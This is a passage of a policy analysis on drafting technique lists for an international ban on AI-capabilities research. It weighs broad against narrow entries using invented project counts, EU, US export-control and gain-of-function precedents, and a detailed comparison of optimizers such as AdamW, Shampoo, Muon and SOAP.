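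The model also needs a single k, so states would have to agree on one, though perhaps not exactly. A state that sets k at 5 and a state that sets it at 50 would both choose the family entry. But if one state thinks k is 1 and another thinks it is 150, each would consider the other's preferred entry a bad mistake. As Diver's argument suggests, they might then sign something vague and interpret it differently at home. Suppose half of all projects take place in states that read the text as a field entry, and half in states that read it as a technique entry. Overreach is then 276 + 1 = 277 and leakage is 1 + 16 = 17, both worse than if every state had applied the family entry. The strict states would also give up research without getting all the protection they expected, since researchers anywhere can read what the lenient states publish.

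Counting projects treats them as equally important, although a few innovations may account for most of the gains. Suppose one of the 50 projects produces half of the year's progress and the other 49 share the rest equally. The family entry catches 42 projects. It stops 92% of the progress if that project is among them, but only 43% if it isn't. A technique entry that happened to name that project would stop 67%, so a good guess about which technique matters can stop more progress than a broader entry. Harmless projects also vary in importance. Fifty-eight blocked projects might all be minor variations on existing methods, or they might include a better way to find tumours in scans.

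Researchers also change their methods in response to the list. They can see from a narrow entry exactly which nearby methods are still legal, and Kaplow observes that people who face simple tax rules devise complicated schemes to get around them. Suppose the researchers on half of the 18 projects blocked by the technique entry switch to an unlisted method that works equally well. Leakage then rises from 32 to 41, and if all 18 switched successfully, the entry would achieve nothing. A family entry covers more of the alternatives, so perhaps researchers on only 4 of the 42 projects it blocks would get around it, raising leakage from 8 to 12. If nobody can get around the field entry, the boundaries fall to about 1.9 and 49, and broader entries become more attractive.

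Others may respond by giving up legal work. Kaplow notes that people who stand to gain little from an activity may avoid it if finding out what the law says costs too much. A doctoral student who is unsure whether an entry covers her project may well choose another topic. This increases the real overreach of vague entries, but it can also reduce their leakage, because some of the abandoned projects would have improved AI capabilities.

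### How large k should be

Most of the disagreement about k comes from disagreement about the risk of catastrophe. Leaving aside smaller harms and benefits, one can write

k = p × L

where p is the probability that one more leaked project leads to a catastrophe, and L is the number of harmless projects whose loss would be equally bad. To take another invented figure, suppose L is 10 million. Somebody who puts p at 1 in 100,000 gets a k of 100 and should choose the field entry. Somebody who puts it at 1 in 10 million gets a k of 1 and should choose the technique entry. Both probabilities are far too small to measure.

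People who expect catastrophe have strong reasons to set k very high. If superintelligence built with current techniques would kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, then L is enormous and even a tiny p gives a large k. Governments can also delete an entry that turns out to be too broad, but they cannot take back a published method.

Some people may set k low because they doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe. Others may accept the danger but think that one leaked project adds little to it while a cap on computation is in force, especially if most progress at the frontier has come from more computation, as Mertens and colleagues found. Others care more about the science that a ban would stop. Since k compares a missed project with a blocked one, a person who values harmless research ten times more highly has a k ten times smaller. A k of 100 would fall to 10, and that person would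 choose the family entry instead of the field entry. Anyone who expects faster AI progress to do more good than harm would set k at or below zero and want no list.

When k is uncertain, the higher estimate tends to dominate the average. Somebody who is 90% sure that k is 1, but sees a 10% chance that it is 1,000, has an average k of about 101. On the model's assumptions she should choose the field entry, although she mostly agrees with the sceptics. A sceptic can object that the figure of 1,000 is a guess, and that a large enough guess would justify forbidding almost anything. The objection has some force, because banning all 1,000 projects is the best choice in the model once k exceeds 199. Even MIRI's November draft does not go that far, since it allows for applied work.

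They can defend that choice without lowering k, because overreach can cause leakage. If a ban is so broad that governments abandon the agreement, all 50 capability-advancing projects go ahead. Suppose the field entry creates a risk of collapse that the family entry does not. Once that risk reaches one in eight, the field entry's expected leakage is 8 projects, the same as the family entry's, and it still blocks almost ten times as many harmless projects. The result is the same if the agreement survives but researchers who think the ban absurd carry on with one in eight of the capability-advancing projects it covers. In either case, no value of k makes the field entry the better choice.

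## Broad entries and the unrelated work they cover

In the invented example, the field-level entry blocked 552 harmless projects. A real entry such as "optimization methods" could block far more, because several large subjects outside AI consist mainly of research on optimization.

### What "optimization methods" covers

On an ordinary reading, the entry covers every new procedure for mathematical optimization, and researchers in at least five fields develop such procedures.

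Convex optimization deals with problems in which a method that keeps making small improvements cannot get stuck on a solution worse than the best one. Many problems in radiotherapy planning take this form. The planner has to set the intensity of each beam so that the tumour receives the prescribed dose and the organs around it receive as little radiation as possible. A project might look for an algorithm that finds the best plan while the patient waits.

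Operations research applies mathematics to decisions in large organizations, such as where a city should station its ambulances to keep the average response time short. Statisticians often use maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. A statistician who devises a faster way to find those values for a drug trial with missing data is working on an optimization method. A control engineer is also working on one when improving an office block's heating with model predictive control, in which a controller plans the next few hours, carries out the first step, and then plans again.

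Numerical linear algebra seems further away, but it overlaps with optimization too. An engineer who calculates how a bridge bends under traffic has to solve a system of equations Ax = b, often with millions of unknowns. For most such structures A is symmetric and positive definite, and then the solution is also the x that minimizes

½ xᵀAx − bᵀx

because the gradient of this expression is Ax − b, which is zero exactly where Ax = b. The conjugate gradient method, a standard solver since the 1950s, works by minimizing this expression step by step. A better version of it for bridges would be illegal under the entry.

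Programmers also use "optimization" to mean making a program run faster. If a court accepted that usage, the entry would cover much of the research on compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a chip.

### The AI Act's list of techniques

The European Commission proposed almost the same words in its April 2021 draft of the AI Act. The draft, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), defined an AI system as software "developed with one or more of the techniques and approaches listed in Annex I" that can produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The three points of Annex I were (a) machine learning, (b) logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, and (c) "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods."

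In November 2021 the Council of the European Union compiled comments from 17 member states, at least eight of which found the definition or the list too broad or confusing. Denmark objected that points (b) and (c) included traditional software, and Sweden said they described data-driven software in general more than AI. Estonia singled out "statistical approaches" as too broad. France suggested deleting point (b) but did not comment on the statistics and optimization in point (c). Spain thought that Bayesian estimation and statistical approaches would confuse people about what AI is, but it also asked for a fourth point covering game theory, social choice and negotiation.

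The Netherlands was concerned that a broad definition, a long list of techniques and broad high-risk areas would together burden small companies whose algorithms posed minimal risk. Most of the proposed duties applied only to systems with high-risk uses, which a separate annex listed, so a statistical model with no such use could match the list of techniques in Annex I without much consequence. A list of prohibited research has no such second condition, so the same wording would do much more harm there.

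The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, and it has no list of techniques. An introductory recital still mentions machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as ways to make a system infer, but not statistics or optimization. In its guidelines of February 2025, the Commission also excludes systems that improve mathematical optimization or speed up well-established optimization methods. It accepts that these systems can infer but treats them as basic data processing, and it counts long-established use as a sign that a system belongs in this group.

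That solution would not work well for research. An exemption for established methods helps a company that runs an old algorithm, but researchers are usually trying to find new ones.

### The 2018 notice on emerging technologies

The US Commerce Department also began with broad headings, but it used them to search for narrower ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) asked the public which new technologies were important enough to national security to need export controls. It listed 14 general categories. The AI and machine learning category had 11 areas, including neural networks, reinforcement learning, natural language processing, expert systems, and planning. The examples given for planning were scheduling and game playing, so that entry would have covered work on train timetables.

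*Research Stakeholders Urge Caution in Creating Export Controls for 'Emerging Technologies'* (Schwarber, 2019) reports that more than 200 responses arrived. IBM supported controls on a narrow list but complained that many of the categories included "longstanding and widely used technologies with global availability". The Optical Society pointed out that nearly all 14 areas depended on optics in some way, so controls could affect its members' work even though optics was not a category. The National Venture Capital Association worried about start-ups, which would need licences before their foreign employees could work on a controlled technology.

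Several respondents also proposed ways to narrow the entries. ASME's *Department of Commerce’s Proposed Export Controls Deemed a Hazard to Innovation* quotes a statement in which university associations asked for controls only on "very specific developmental technologies", defined by technical parameters, as is usual in existing export rules. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Comments on Emerging Technologies ANPRM* (2019) asked the Bureau to state, for each control, which military or intelligence application it addressed and why it would not harm domestic research.

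The first AI control that followed was extremely narrow. In January 2020 the Bureau restricted exports of software for training a deep convolutional neural network (a type of model used mainly on images) to find objects in satellite and aerial imagery. The rule covered only software with four specified features, including a graphical interface for picking out examples of the object. It left neural networks in general uncontrolled, so it had little effect on ordinary research, but it would not have covered a similar program without the graphical interface.

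The notice also excluded "fundamental research", which in export law broadly means research whose results the researchers intend to publish. Universities and scientific societies welcomed this. Export controls can exclude such research because they aim to stop particular technology from reaching particular countries, and published results are available to everyone anyway. The same exclusion would undermine a research ban, because newly published methods are what its drafters most want to prevent.

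### The review of gain-of-function grants

In the most recent case, officials applied a broad definition to projects already under way. Gain-of-function research enhances pathogens in a laboratory to understand them better. In May 2025, an executive order halted US federal funding for "dangerous" research of this kind, which it defined by the research's outcomes. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) quotes the White House as saying the order would "discourage subjective interpretation", and reports that violators could lose federal life-sciences grants for up to five years.

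Before the detailed guidance came out, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, told grant holders to search their own work for such potentially dangerous projects and to identify safe ways to halt them (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In a June notice, NIH (2025) set a June 30 deadline, extended the review to unfunded collaborations, and ruled out exceptions for projects that met the definition.

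In July NIH suspended more than 40 grants, and a letter from its principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, flagged another 172 for possible suspension. These figures come from Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis and cites reports in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Washington Post*. The group counted at least 22 tuberculosis grants among those suspended, more than earlier press tallies had. NIH had flagged 12 of the 22 under the part of the definition that covers making an agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect. The group replies that most of the suspended tuberculosis studies examined how the bacterium becomes resistant or survives treatment, and that others tried to weaken it.

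Officials inside NIH disagreed as well. According to Treatment Action Group's summary of the *Washington Post* report, Memoli overrode agency experts and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that they had judged safe. In a statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said it had asked staff for every project that could meet the definition, but they had "inappropriately" decided which projects did and shortened the list. Memoli ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

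The two accounts are compatible because the staff assessed whether each project was dangerous, while Memoli wanted to know whether it might be. When officials pause every project that might match a definition, the number blocked depends on the definition's widest plausible reading, even if officials release most of them in a final decision.

In July 2026 the government replaced an older policy built mainly around specified pathogens with one that could apply to any biological agent. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that institutions with federal life-sciences funding must now check all their life-sciences projects, including ones that nobody suspects of being dangerous. The policy softens the ban with a middle category of "potential" dangerous research, which can still receive funding after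 a risk-benefit analysis and a review by an independent body. Governments therefore do not always narrow a broad definition after complaints, and here the government seems to have considered a fixed list of pathogens too narrow.

### How strong the argument against broad entries is

The argument holds only if the additional work that a broad entry covers is harmless, the entry would deter people from doing it, and the loss would be large.

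Most work in the five fields probably would not undermine a halt on AI. Research on where to station ambulances, for example, does not bring anybody closer to superintelligence. But some of the work has mattered a great deal to AI. Stochastic gradient descent goes back to a 1951 paper by two statisticians, Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, and Muon relies on an iteration from numerical linear algebra. Nobody knows which result from these fields will be useful next, which is a reason to keep the entry broad. In both examples, though, somebody had to adapt the mathematics to neural networks before it helped AI, and a narrower entry could forbid that adaptation.

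The evidence for deterrence is mostly indirect. The suspensions show that NIH stopped projects, not that researchers gave them up out of caution. Researchers do have a financial reason to be cautious, though. Suppose a project brings in one year's worth of grants and a violation costs five years' worth. A researcher who cared only about the money would drop the project if she put the chance of punishment above one in five. If the penalty cost her whole university its grants for five years, and it had a hundred projects of the same size, its lawyers would want her to stop at a chance of one in 500.

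Enforcing a broad entry selectively would reduce the number of punishments, but it would probably reduce deterrence by less. Inspectors have limited time, so they might pursue people working on language models and ignore those working on bridges. But at one in 500, the university's lawyers would need to be almost certain of the inspectors' restraint, and an informal policy cannot give them that certainty. Enforcement can also become stricter without any change in the text. NIH's own staff tried to apply the definition selectively, and their superior overruled them within weeks.

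Selective enforcement causes a further problem in a treaty. If one state ignores violations by its operations researchers, another may ignore violations by its AI companies and call that discretion too. Inspectors could not easily tell leniency from cheating. A government could avoid this by publishing in advance a list of fields in which it will not enforce the entry, and researchers could rely on that list if other states agreed to it. But the agreed list would amount to a set of exemptions, and it would be simpler to write those into the entry.

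The size of the loss is the hardest premise to establish. Treatment Action Group notes that tuberculosis kills more people than any other single infectious agent, about 1.3 million a year, so even a small delay in finding new drugs could lead to many deaths. It does not estimate how many deaths the suspended studies would have prevented, and such an estimate may be impossible. A letter led by the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) says that the suspensions make the United States more vulnerable to infectious disease, but it doesn't give a figure either.

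A ban on optimization research would also leave existing methods in use. Hospitals could still plan radiotherapy and railways could still draw up timetables with today's software. They would miss out on later improvements, and that loss would grow the longer the ban lasted. It might be tolerable after two years but would probably be serious after twenty, when universities might also have few people left who could restart the work.

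Even if all three premises are true, someone who thinks one missed capability-advancing project is as bad as hundreds of blocked harmless ones may still want the broad entry. The argument against broad entries is strongest where narrower wording would give nearly the same protection, so it depends a good deal on whether qualifiers work.

### Qualifiers that narrow the entry

Drafters could add "for neural networks", "for general-purpose models" or "above a stated scale" to the entry. The table shows how each qualifier, used alone, would apply to six projects. The scale limit is 10²² FLOP, below which Scher and colleagues would leave training runs unmonitored.

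| Project | "Optimization methods" | "… for neural networks" | "… for general-purpose models" | "… above 10²² FLOP" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster solver for bridge calculations | Illegal | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Timetable solver that uses a neural network to guess good starting points | Illegal | Illegal | Legal | Legal |
| Optimizer that helps only X-ray models | Illegal | Illegal | Legal | Usually legal |
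| Method for fitting a very large climate simulation to observations | Illegal | Legal | Legal | Illegal |
| AdamW, a variant of Adam, when it was new in 2017 | Illegal | Illegal | Legal | Legal |
| Warp specialization in 2014 | Illegal if the term includes making programs faster | Legal | Legal | Legal |

Adding "for neural networks" offers the best trade-off. It allows nearly all the work in the five fields and still covers AdamW, an optimizer that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 later used. It still blocks medical and scientific projects that use neural networks, and more of them do so every year. Its boundary is also unclear, because logistic regression, which doctors have long used to estimate a patient's risk of disease, is mathematically the same as a single-layer neural network. A drafter would need to say how many layers a model must have to count as a neural network, or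 exempt such models by name.

The qualifier "for general-purpose models" also exempts the X-ray team and the timetable researchers, but many methods start out in specialized models. AdamW was initially tested mainly on image classification. Byte-pair encoding, which splits rare words into common pieces and is now a usual first step in language models, came from research on machine translation. Work on both would have been legal until somebody tried them on a general-purpose model, and by then every developer could have read how they worked.

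Inspectors can measure scale, and a scale qualifier protects students and small laboratories, but it can also catch scientists who use very large computers for unrelated work. An exascale supercomputer, which performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, would reach a limit of 10²² operations in under three hours. A scale qualifier also exempts a large share of AI research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the computation behind 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. By a count of its table, 24 of them took less than 10²² FLOP in the papers that introduced them. Lowering the limit to 10¹⁹ FLOP, only slightly more than Karpathy used to reproduce GPT-2 small, would still leave 11 of the 36 legal.

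These counts have errors in both directions. Barnett warns that published papers leave out failed experiments, so the real totals were higher, but also that researchers could have managed with less compute if they had needed to. A scale limit would give them a strong reason to do so. A limit on each training run instead of the whole project would exempt still more research.

The July 2026 biology policy has another kind of qualifier, which separates design from construction. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" takes part. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify a dangerous agent from such a design. An AI list could similarly exempt mathematics that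 nobody has yet tried in a training run, such as proofs about convex functions. This would protect researchers less than it does in biology, because an equation may be turned into an optimizer in an afternoon of programming, without the laboratory needed to make an organism.

### Warp specialization

Each qualifier in the table allows warp specialization. A graphics chip (GPU) runs threads in groups of 32 called warps. Programmers usually have all the warps do the same calculation on different data. In warp specialization, they give the warps different jobs so that, for example, some can fetch data while others calculate.

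Michael Bauer, Sean Treichler and Alex Aiken used the technique in a 2014 paper on Singe, a compiler that produced fast GPU code for simulating combustion chemistry. The work was unrelated to language models. Barnett classes it as academic research that took a negligible number of operations, on hardware capable of about 4.5 trillion operations a second, less than 1% of the capacity of one H100 chip.

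Nearly eleven years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained DeepSeek-V3. Parts of the model sit on different chips, which constantly exchange data. DeepSeek's engineers assigned sending, forwarding and receiving this data to different warps, and cited the combustion paper for the technique.

In 2015, an analyst counting errors would have recorded a ban on the combustion work as overreach, but in 2025 the same analyst would probably have recorded the lack of a ban as leakage. Waiting for a project's results therefore does not settle its classification, which can depend on how long the analyst waits. To cover the paper in 2014, a list would have needed an entry such as "methods for running programs faster on GPUs", which would also have stopped work on weather forecasts, molecular simulation and animated films.

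Stopping the paper may not have done much good. Warp specialization changes how fast a chip finishes a calculation but not the result, and Barnett did not measure how much time it saved DeepSeek. Engineers who needed to overlap communication with calculation might well have thought of the technique themselves.

An entry limited to neural networks would have left the 2014 combustion paper legal and could have covered DeepSeek's adaptation of it. But that adaptation was a set of programming decisions inside the company's own software, and an inspector would have had to read the code to find it. The November draft makes reading the code unnecessary for a run as large as DeepSeek-V3's, because the run itself would be illegal. In a run too small for the draft's code checks, however, a developer could use the paper's technique without anyone inspecting the code.

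## Narrow entries tested on optimizers

The entry "second-order optimizers for transformers" would have allowed the combustion paper and nearly all the work in the five fields. The research it would have prohibited depends on how "second-order" is defined, and people could easily disagree about which of the optimizers tried on language models fit the term.

### Gradient descent, Adam and AdamW

Because stochastic gradient descent uses one learning rate η for all parameters, it works badly if one parameter's gradient is usually a thousand times larger than another's. Adam gets around this by keeping two running averages for each parameter:

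m = β₁ × (old m) + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × (old v) + (1 − β₂) × g²

new parameter = old parameter − η × m / √v

Here g is the parameter's gradient, and β₁ and β₂ are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how slowly Adam reduces the weight of past gradients. Averaging g smooths out random variation between batches of text. √v is roughly the usual size of g, so dividing by it gives all parameters steps of similar size. AdamW also subtracts η × λ × (old parameter), where λ is a small number. This subtraction, called weight decay, pulls every parameter slightly towards zero.

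If β₁ and β₂ are both 0, Adam uses only the current gradient, g. Then m equals g and √v equals the absolute value of g, so every parameter moves up or down by exactly η.

### The strict and loose meanings of "second-order"

Strictly, a second-order method uses curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes. Suppose the loss is 2x² and x is 3. The gradient is 4x = 12 and the curvature is 4. Gradient descent uses only the gradient, so the researcher has to guess how large a step to take. Newton's method also uses the curvature. It subtracts 12 ÷ 4 = 3 from x and reaches the minimum at x = 0 in one step.

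Newton's method needs the Hessian, which is enormous, and can step uphill where the curvature is negative. Researchers therefore often replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss function but ignores the curvature of the model. For language models, this matrix has no negative curvature.

Few of the optimizers that people call second-order compute either matrix. In a footnote to *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) call an optimizer second-order if its matrix P has nonzero numbers off the diagonal. Shampoo and Muon meet this definition, and so does SOAP, a 2024 descendant of Shampoo. But SOAP could equally be called a form of Adam, because it uses Shampoo's two tables to rotate the gradient into new coordinates, takes an Adam step there, and rotates the result back.

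*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) sorts eleven optimizers differently. It calls Muon and SOAP "matrix-based" and puts only Sophia in a class that approximates the Hessian. Sophia estimates curvature directly, but only along the Hessian's diagonal. It is therefore second-order in the mathematical sense but first-order by the footnote's test, and Muon is the reverse.

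Some researchers have described Adam as an approximate second-order method. A court that accepted this description would find that the entry covers Adam, the standard optimizer for language models.

### One update with two derivations

Shampoo treats each block of parameters as a matrix W. If G is the gradient for that block and Gᵀ is G with its rows and columns swapped, the update is

L = (old L) + G Gᵀ

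R = (old R) + Gᵀ G

new W = old W − η × L^(−1/4) × G × R^(−1/4)

L records how the gradients in different rows have varied together, and R does the same for columns.

Keller Jordan and colleagues published Muon in 2024. It has no L or R and keeps only a running sum of past gradients:

M = μ × (old M) + G

new W = old W − η × U Vᵀ

U and V come from the singular value decomposition, M = UΣVᵀ. In effect, this splits M into separate patterns. U and V describe the patterns, and Σ lists their strengths, called singular values. UVᵀ keeps the patterns and sets every strength to 1. Computing the decomposition exactly is slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with about five rounds of matrix multiplication, called a Newton-Schulz iteration.

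The two updates look different, but they are the same if neither optimizer has any history. In that case L = GGᵀ and R = GᵀG. If G = UΣVᵀ, then L^(−1/4) = UΣ^(−1/2)Uᵀ and R^(−1/4) = VΣ^(−1/2)Vᵀ, so Shampoo's step is

L^(−1/4) × G × R^(−1/4) = U × Σ^(−1/2) × Σ × Σ^(−1/2) × Vᵀ = U Vᵀ

Without momentum (μ = 0), M is simply G, and Muon's step is also UVᵀ.

An example with a block of four parameters shows how this differs from the older methods. Let G = [[3, 1], [1, 3]], where each inner list is a row. G is the sum of [[2, 2], [2, 2]], a pattern of strength 4, and [[1, −1], [−1, 1]], a pattern of strength 2. The table gives the matrix that each optimizer subtracts, omitting the factor η.

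| Optimizer, without history | Matrix subtracted | Strength of first pattern | Strength of second pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | [[3, 1], [1, 3]] | 4 | 2 |
| Adam | [[1, 1], [1, 1]] | 2 | 0 |
| Shampoo | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | 1 | 1 |
| Muon | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | 1 | 1 |

Adam loses the weaker pattern completely here, while Shampoo and Muon give both patterns equal weight. Muon's result is only approximate in practice, since five Newton-Schulz rounds with the usual coefficients turn this G into about [[0.90, −0.21], [−0.21, 0.90]], with strengths of 0.69 and 1.11.

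Researchers have derived the step UVᵀ in two ways. In one derivation, Shampoo's L and R approximate the Gauss-Newton matrix for one layer at a time, so the step is a cheap version of a second-order step. The other comes from Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*. They choose the change ΔW that minimizes

⟨G, ΔW⟩ + (λ/2) × ‖ΔW‖²

The first term multiplies matching entries of G and ΔW and adds them up, which predicts the change in loss from the gradient alone. The second term penalizes large steps, and λ sets how heavily. The result depends on the norm used to measure the size of a step. Ordinary length gives gradient descent, the largest single entry gives Adam without averaging, and the spectral norm (the largest singular value) gives UVᵀ.

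The example confirms this. Among steps with a spectral norm of 1, the matrix for Shampoo and Muon, [[1, 0], [0, 1]], has a predicted improvement of 3 + 3 = 6. Gradient descent's matrix, shrunk to the same norm, gives 5, and Adam's gives 4. If the largest entry must be 1 instead, Adam's matrix gives the largest improvement, 8, compared with 6.7 for gradient descent and 6 for Shampoo and Muon. The derivation doesn't use the Hessian or an estimate of it, and Bernstein and Newhouse call all these methods "squarely first-order".

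Whether UVᵀ falls under the entry therefore depends on which derivation one accepts, and an inspector cannot tell from the code which one the programmer had in mind. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), a paper from the company Essential AI, contains both derivations. It introduces Muon as "the simplest instantiation of a second-order optimizer" and then derives it as steepest descent under the spectral norm.

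An optimizer's accepted derivation can also change. Shampoo was introduced in 2018 as an extension of AdaGrad, a method from convex optimization. Later researchers reinterpreted it as a way to approximate curvature, and Bernstein and Newhouse reinterpreted it again in 2024. If an entry depended on the derivation, Shampoo's legal status could have changed twice although its formula stayed the same.

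A court could still look for differences between the full algorithms. Shampoo adds up products of many gradients, and the claim that it approximates curvature rests mainly on that history. The claim is weaker for Muon, which adds up the gradients themselves. A careful judge might well decide that Shampoo is second-order but that Muon, the one a large AI company adopted, is not. Bernstein and Newhouse were two of Muon's seven authors, so its inventors could honestly have told the judge that it came from first-order theory.

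### How much the new optimizers save

The measurement most favourable to Muon comes from Moonshot AI, the company that develops the Kimi models. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) searched for good AdamW settings and trained five models of 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters with each of Muon and AdamW. According to the fitted curves, Muon needed about 52% of the FLOP that AdamW needed to reach the same loss, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.9. AdamW's loss falls slightly faster as computation grows, so the gain should shrink a little in larger runs.

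They also trained a 16-billion-parameter model, Moonlight, on 5.7 trillion tokens. After 1.2 trillion tokens, its results against an otherwise identical AdamW model varied by task. Moonlight scored higher on a programming test (37.2 to 29.3), about the same on general knowledge (60.4 to 60.2), and lower on a set of difficult reasoning tasks (43.2 to 45.3).

Wen and colleagues suspected that many published gains came from poorly tuned baselines. They found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training of a 100-million-parameter model twice as fast. They then thoroughly tuned all eleven optimizers on models of 130 to 520 million parameters, with one to eight times the usual amount of data for each size. AdamW would have needed at most 1.4 times as many tokens to reach any other optimizer's final loss. For Muon and SOAP, this factor was about 1.3 on the smaller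 models but only about 1.1 on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, where Muon no longer improved average scores on standard tests.

They predicted by extrapolation that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Later evidence does not support that. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA, 2026) tested models of 8 to 72 billion parameters on trillions of tokens and found that Muon and SOAP still beat AdamW. The difference was clearest with very large batches of up to 100 million tokens per step, where AdamW's results got worse while Muon's and SOAP's held up. At those batch sizes, an improved version of SOAP did slightly better than Muon.

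Large batches matter because a developer who spreads a run over more chips has to process more text in each step. An optimizer that uses data efficiently at large batch sizes can therefore save time as well as computation. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* likewise finds that Muon continues to need less data than AdamW as batches grow to 16 million tokens. In its tests, models of 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters all needed about 2 billion more tokens with AdamW than with Muon to reach the same loss.

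Muon's own calculations reduce its benefit only slightly. NVIDIA measured how fast two large models trained with each optimizer on its newest chips. Not counting the optimizer's calculations, the chips did about 2% less computation per second with Muon when training Kimi K2, and about 4% less when training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The gain is therefore plausibly between 1.1 and 1.9. If methods improve by a factor of 3 a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a gain of 1.1 equals about one month of progress and a gain of 1.9 about seven. Gundlach and colleagues tested an older change of optimizer, from stochastic gradient descent to Adam, and found that its advantage stayed about the same across their models, which had up to 29 million parameters.

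An optimizer that really uses curvature might save more. Abreu and colleagues tested this by applying the full Gauss-Newton matrix to models of up to 150 million parameters. With extremely large batches, their method reached a target loss in 54 steps, while SOAP took 292 and Muon took about 16 times as many steps as their method. With batches of up to 4 million tokens, their method did about as well as SOAP.

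The 54 steps take a lot of computation, however. The method finds each step by running Muon on a simplified copy of the model, and at the batch sizes used, that takes about 1,800 Muon steps. The paper estimates that its program is about 1.5 times slower than standard training and describes the work as a study of what is possible, not a practical optimizer. The method can do no better than Muon run on the real model with the same small batches. The saving in computation is still hypothetical, though the experiment could help somebody achieve a real one.

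Developers adopted the new optimizers slowly. In 2025 Wen and colleagues could name only one notable large model that used one, Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI trained with a variant of Muon called MuonClip. Muon works only on matrices, so developers who use it still train the remaining parameters with AdamW.

### What the entry would have caught

The table applies the two meanings of "second-order" to the optimizers in these studies. NAdamW is AdamW with a slightly different kind of averaging.

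| Optimizer | Strict meaning: estimates curvature directly | Loose meaning: P has numbers off the diagonal | Measured benefit over AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | Legal | Legal | About 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters |
| Sophia | Illegal | Legal | None of significance below 0.5 billion |
| SOAP | Legal | Illegal | 1.3× on small models, 1.1× at 1.2 billion |
| Muon | Legal | Illegal | 1.1× to 1.9× |
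| Full Gauss-Newton | Illegal | Illegal | Fewer steps, no saving in computation yet |

Although the entry sounds very specific, read strictly it would have banned one optimizer that barely helped and one that is too slow to use, while allowing the useful ones. It would therefore have caused both overreach and leakage.

If "second-order" is read loosely, an entry written at the start of 2024 for "second-order optimizers for transformers" would have covered both SOAP and Muon before they were published. But that depends on a court being willing to read a vague word broadly. A drafter who wrote "Shampoo" instead, to be clear, would probably have missed Muon.

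Even under the loose meaning, a developer could obey the ban and still train models efficiently. In the tests by Wen and colleagues at 1.2 billion parameters, Muon and SOAP were no longer significantly faster than NAdamW, so obeying the ban would have lost a developer almost nothing at that size. The loss would probably have been larger in the large-batch runs that Khona and colleagues studied. The learning rate mattered more than any change of optimizer, and because choosing a learning rate isn't a technique, no technique-level entry could stop a developer from choosing a better one.

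Abreu and colleagues also tested a variant of their method that keeps the exact loss function instead of a second-order approximation. It performed about as well as the original, and they describe it as "notably not a second-order method". If a practical version of full Gauss-Newton ever appeared, researchers could apparently get the same benefit from a variant that falls outside the entry by its inventors' own description.

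The words "for transformers" are also a problem. The largest model Khona and colleagues tested combines transformer layers with layers of another type, so a lawyer could argue that it isn't a transformer.

### The defence of narrow entries

Supporters of narrow entries can reply that this one is just badly worded. A better entry might be "any optimizer that replaces the gradient, or an average of gradients, with an approximation to UVᵀ", which would describe what the method does without using the disputed label.

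With that wording, a doctoral student who knows linear algebra can check her own code before she runs it. An inspector can check it without understanding it, by feeding it a test matrix with strengths of 100 and 1 and looking at the output. Gradient descent would return strengths in the ratio 100 to 1, and Muon would return two strengths close to 1. A court could then rely on a measurement instead of rival experts. This is about as close as a research ban can come to Diver's rule that pilots must retire at 60.

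Narrow entries would also let harmless work continue. Abreu and colleagues mention that researchers have used SOAP to train physics-informed neural networks, which learn solutions to equations such as those for fluid flow. An entry limited to transformers would allow most of that work, while "optimizers for neural networks" would prohibit it. An entry limited to UVᵀ would not cover SOAP at all. People also have less reason to oppose or ignore a ban when they can see that it doesn't cover their own work.

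These advantages are real, and the third is probably the strongest. But better wording makes the entry clearer without making it cover more.

The optimizers that Wen and colleagues call matrix-based have quite different update rules, yet after careful tuning they all saved about a factor of 1.3 on models below 520 million parameters. A ban on UVᵀ would have pushed developers from Muon to SOAP, or to another optimizer called Kron. SOAP and Kron did better than Muon when the models trained on eight times the usual amount of data. In the earlier invented example, researchers on half of the blocked projects found a legal alternative that worked equally well, whereas nearly all researchers blocked from using Muon at small scale could have found one.

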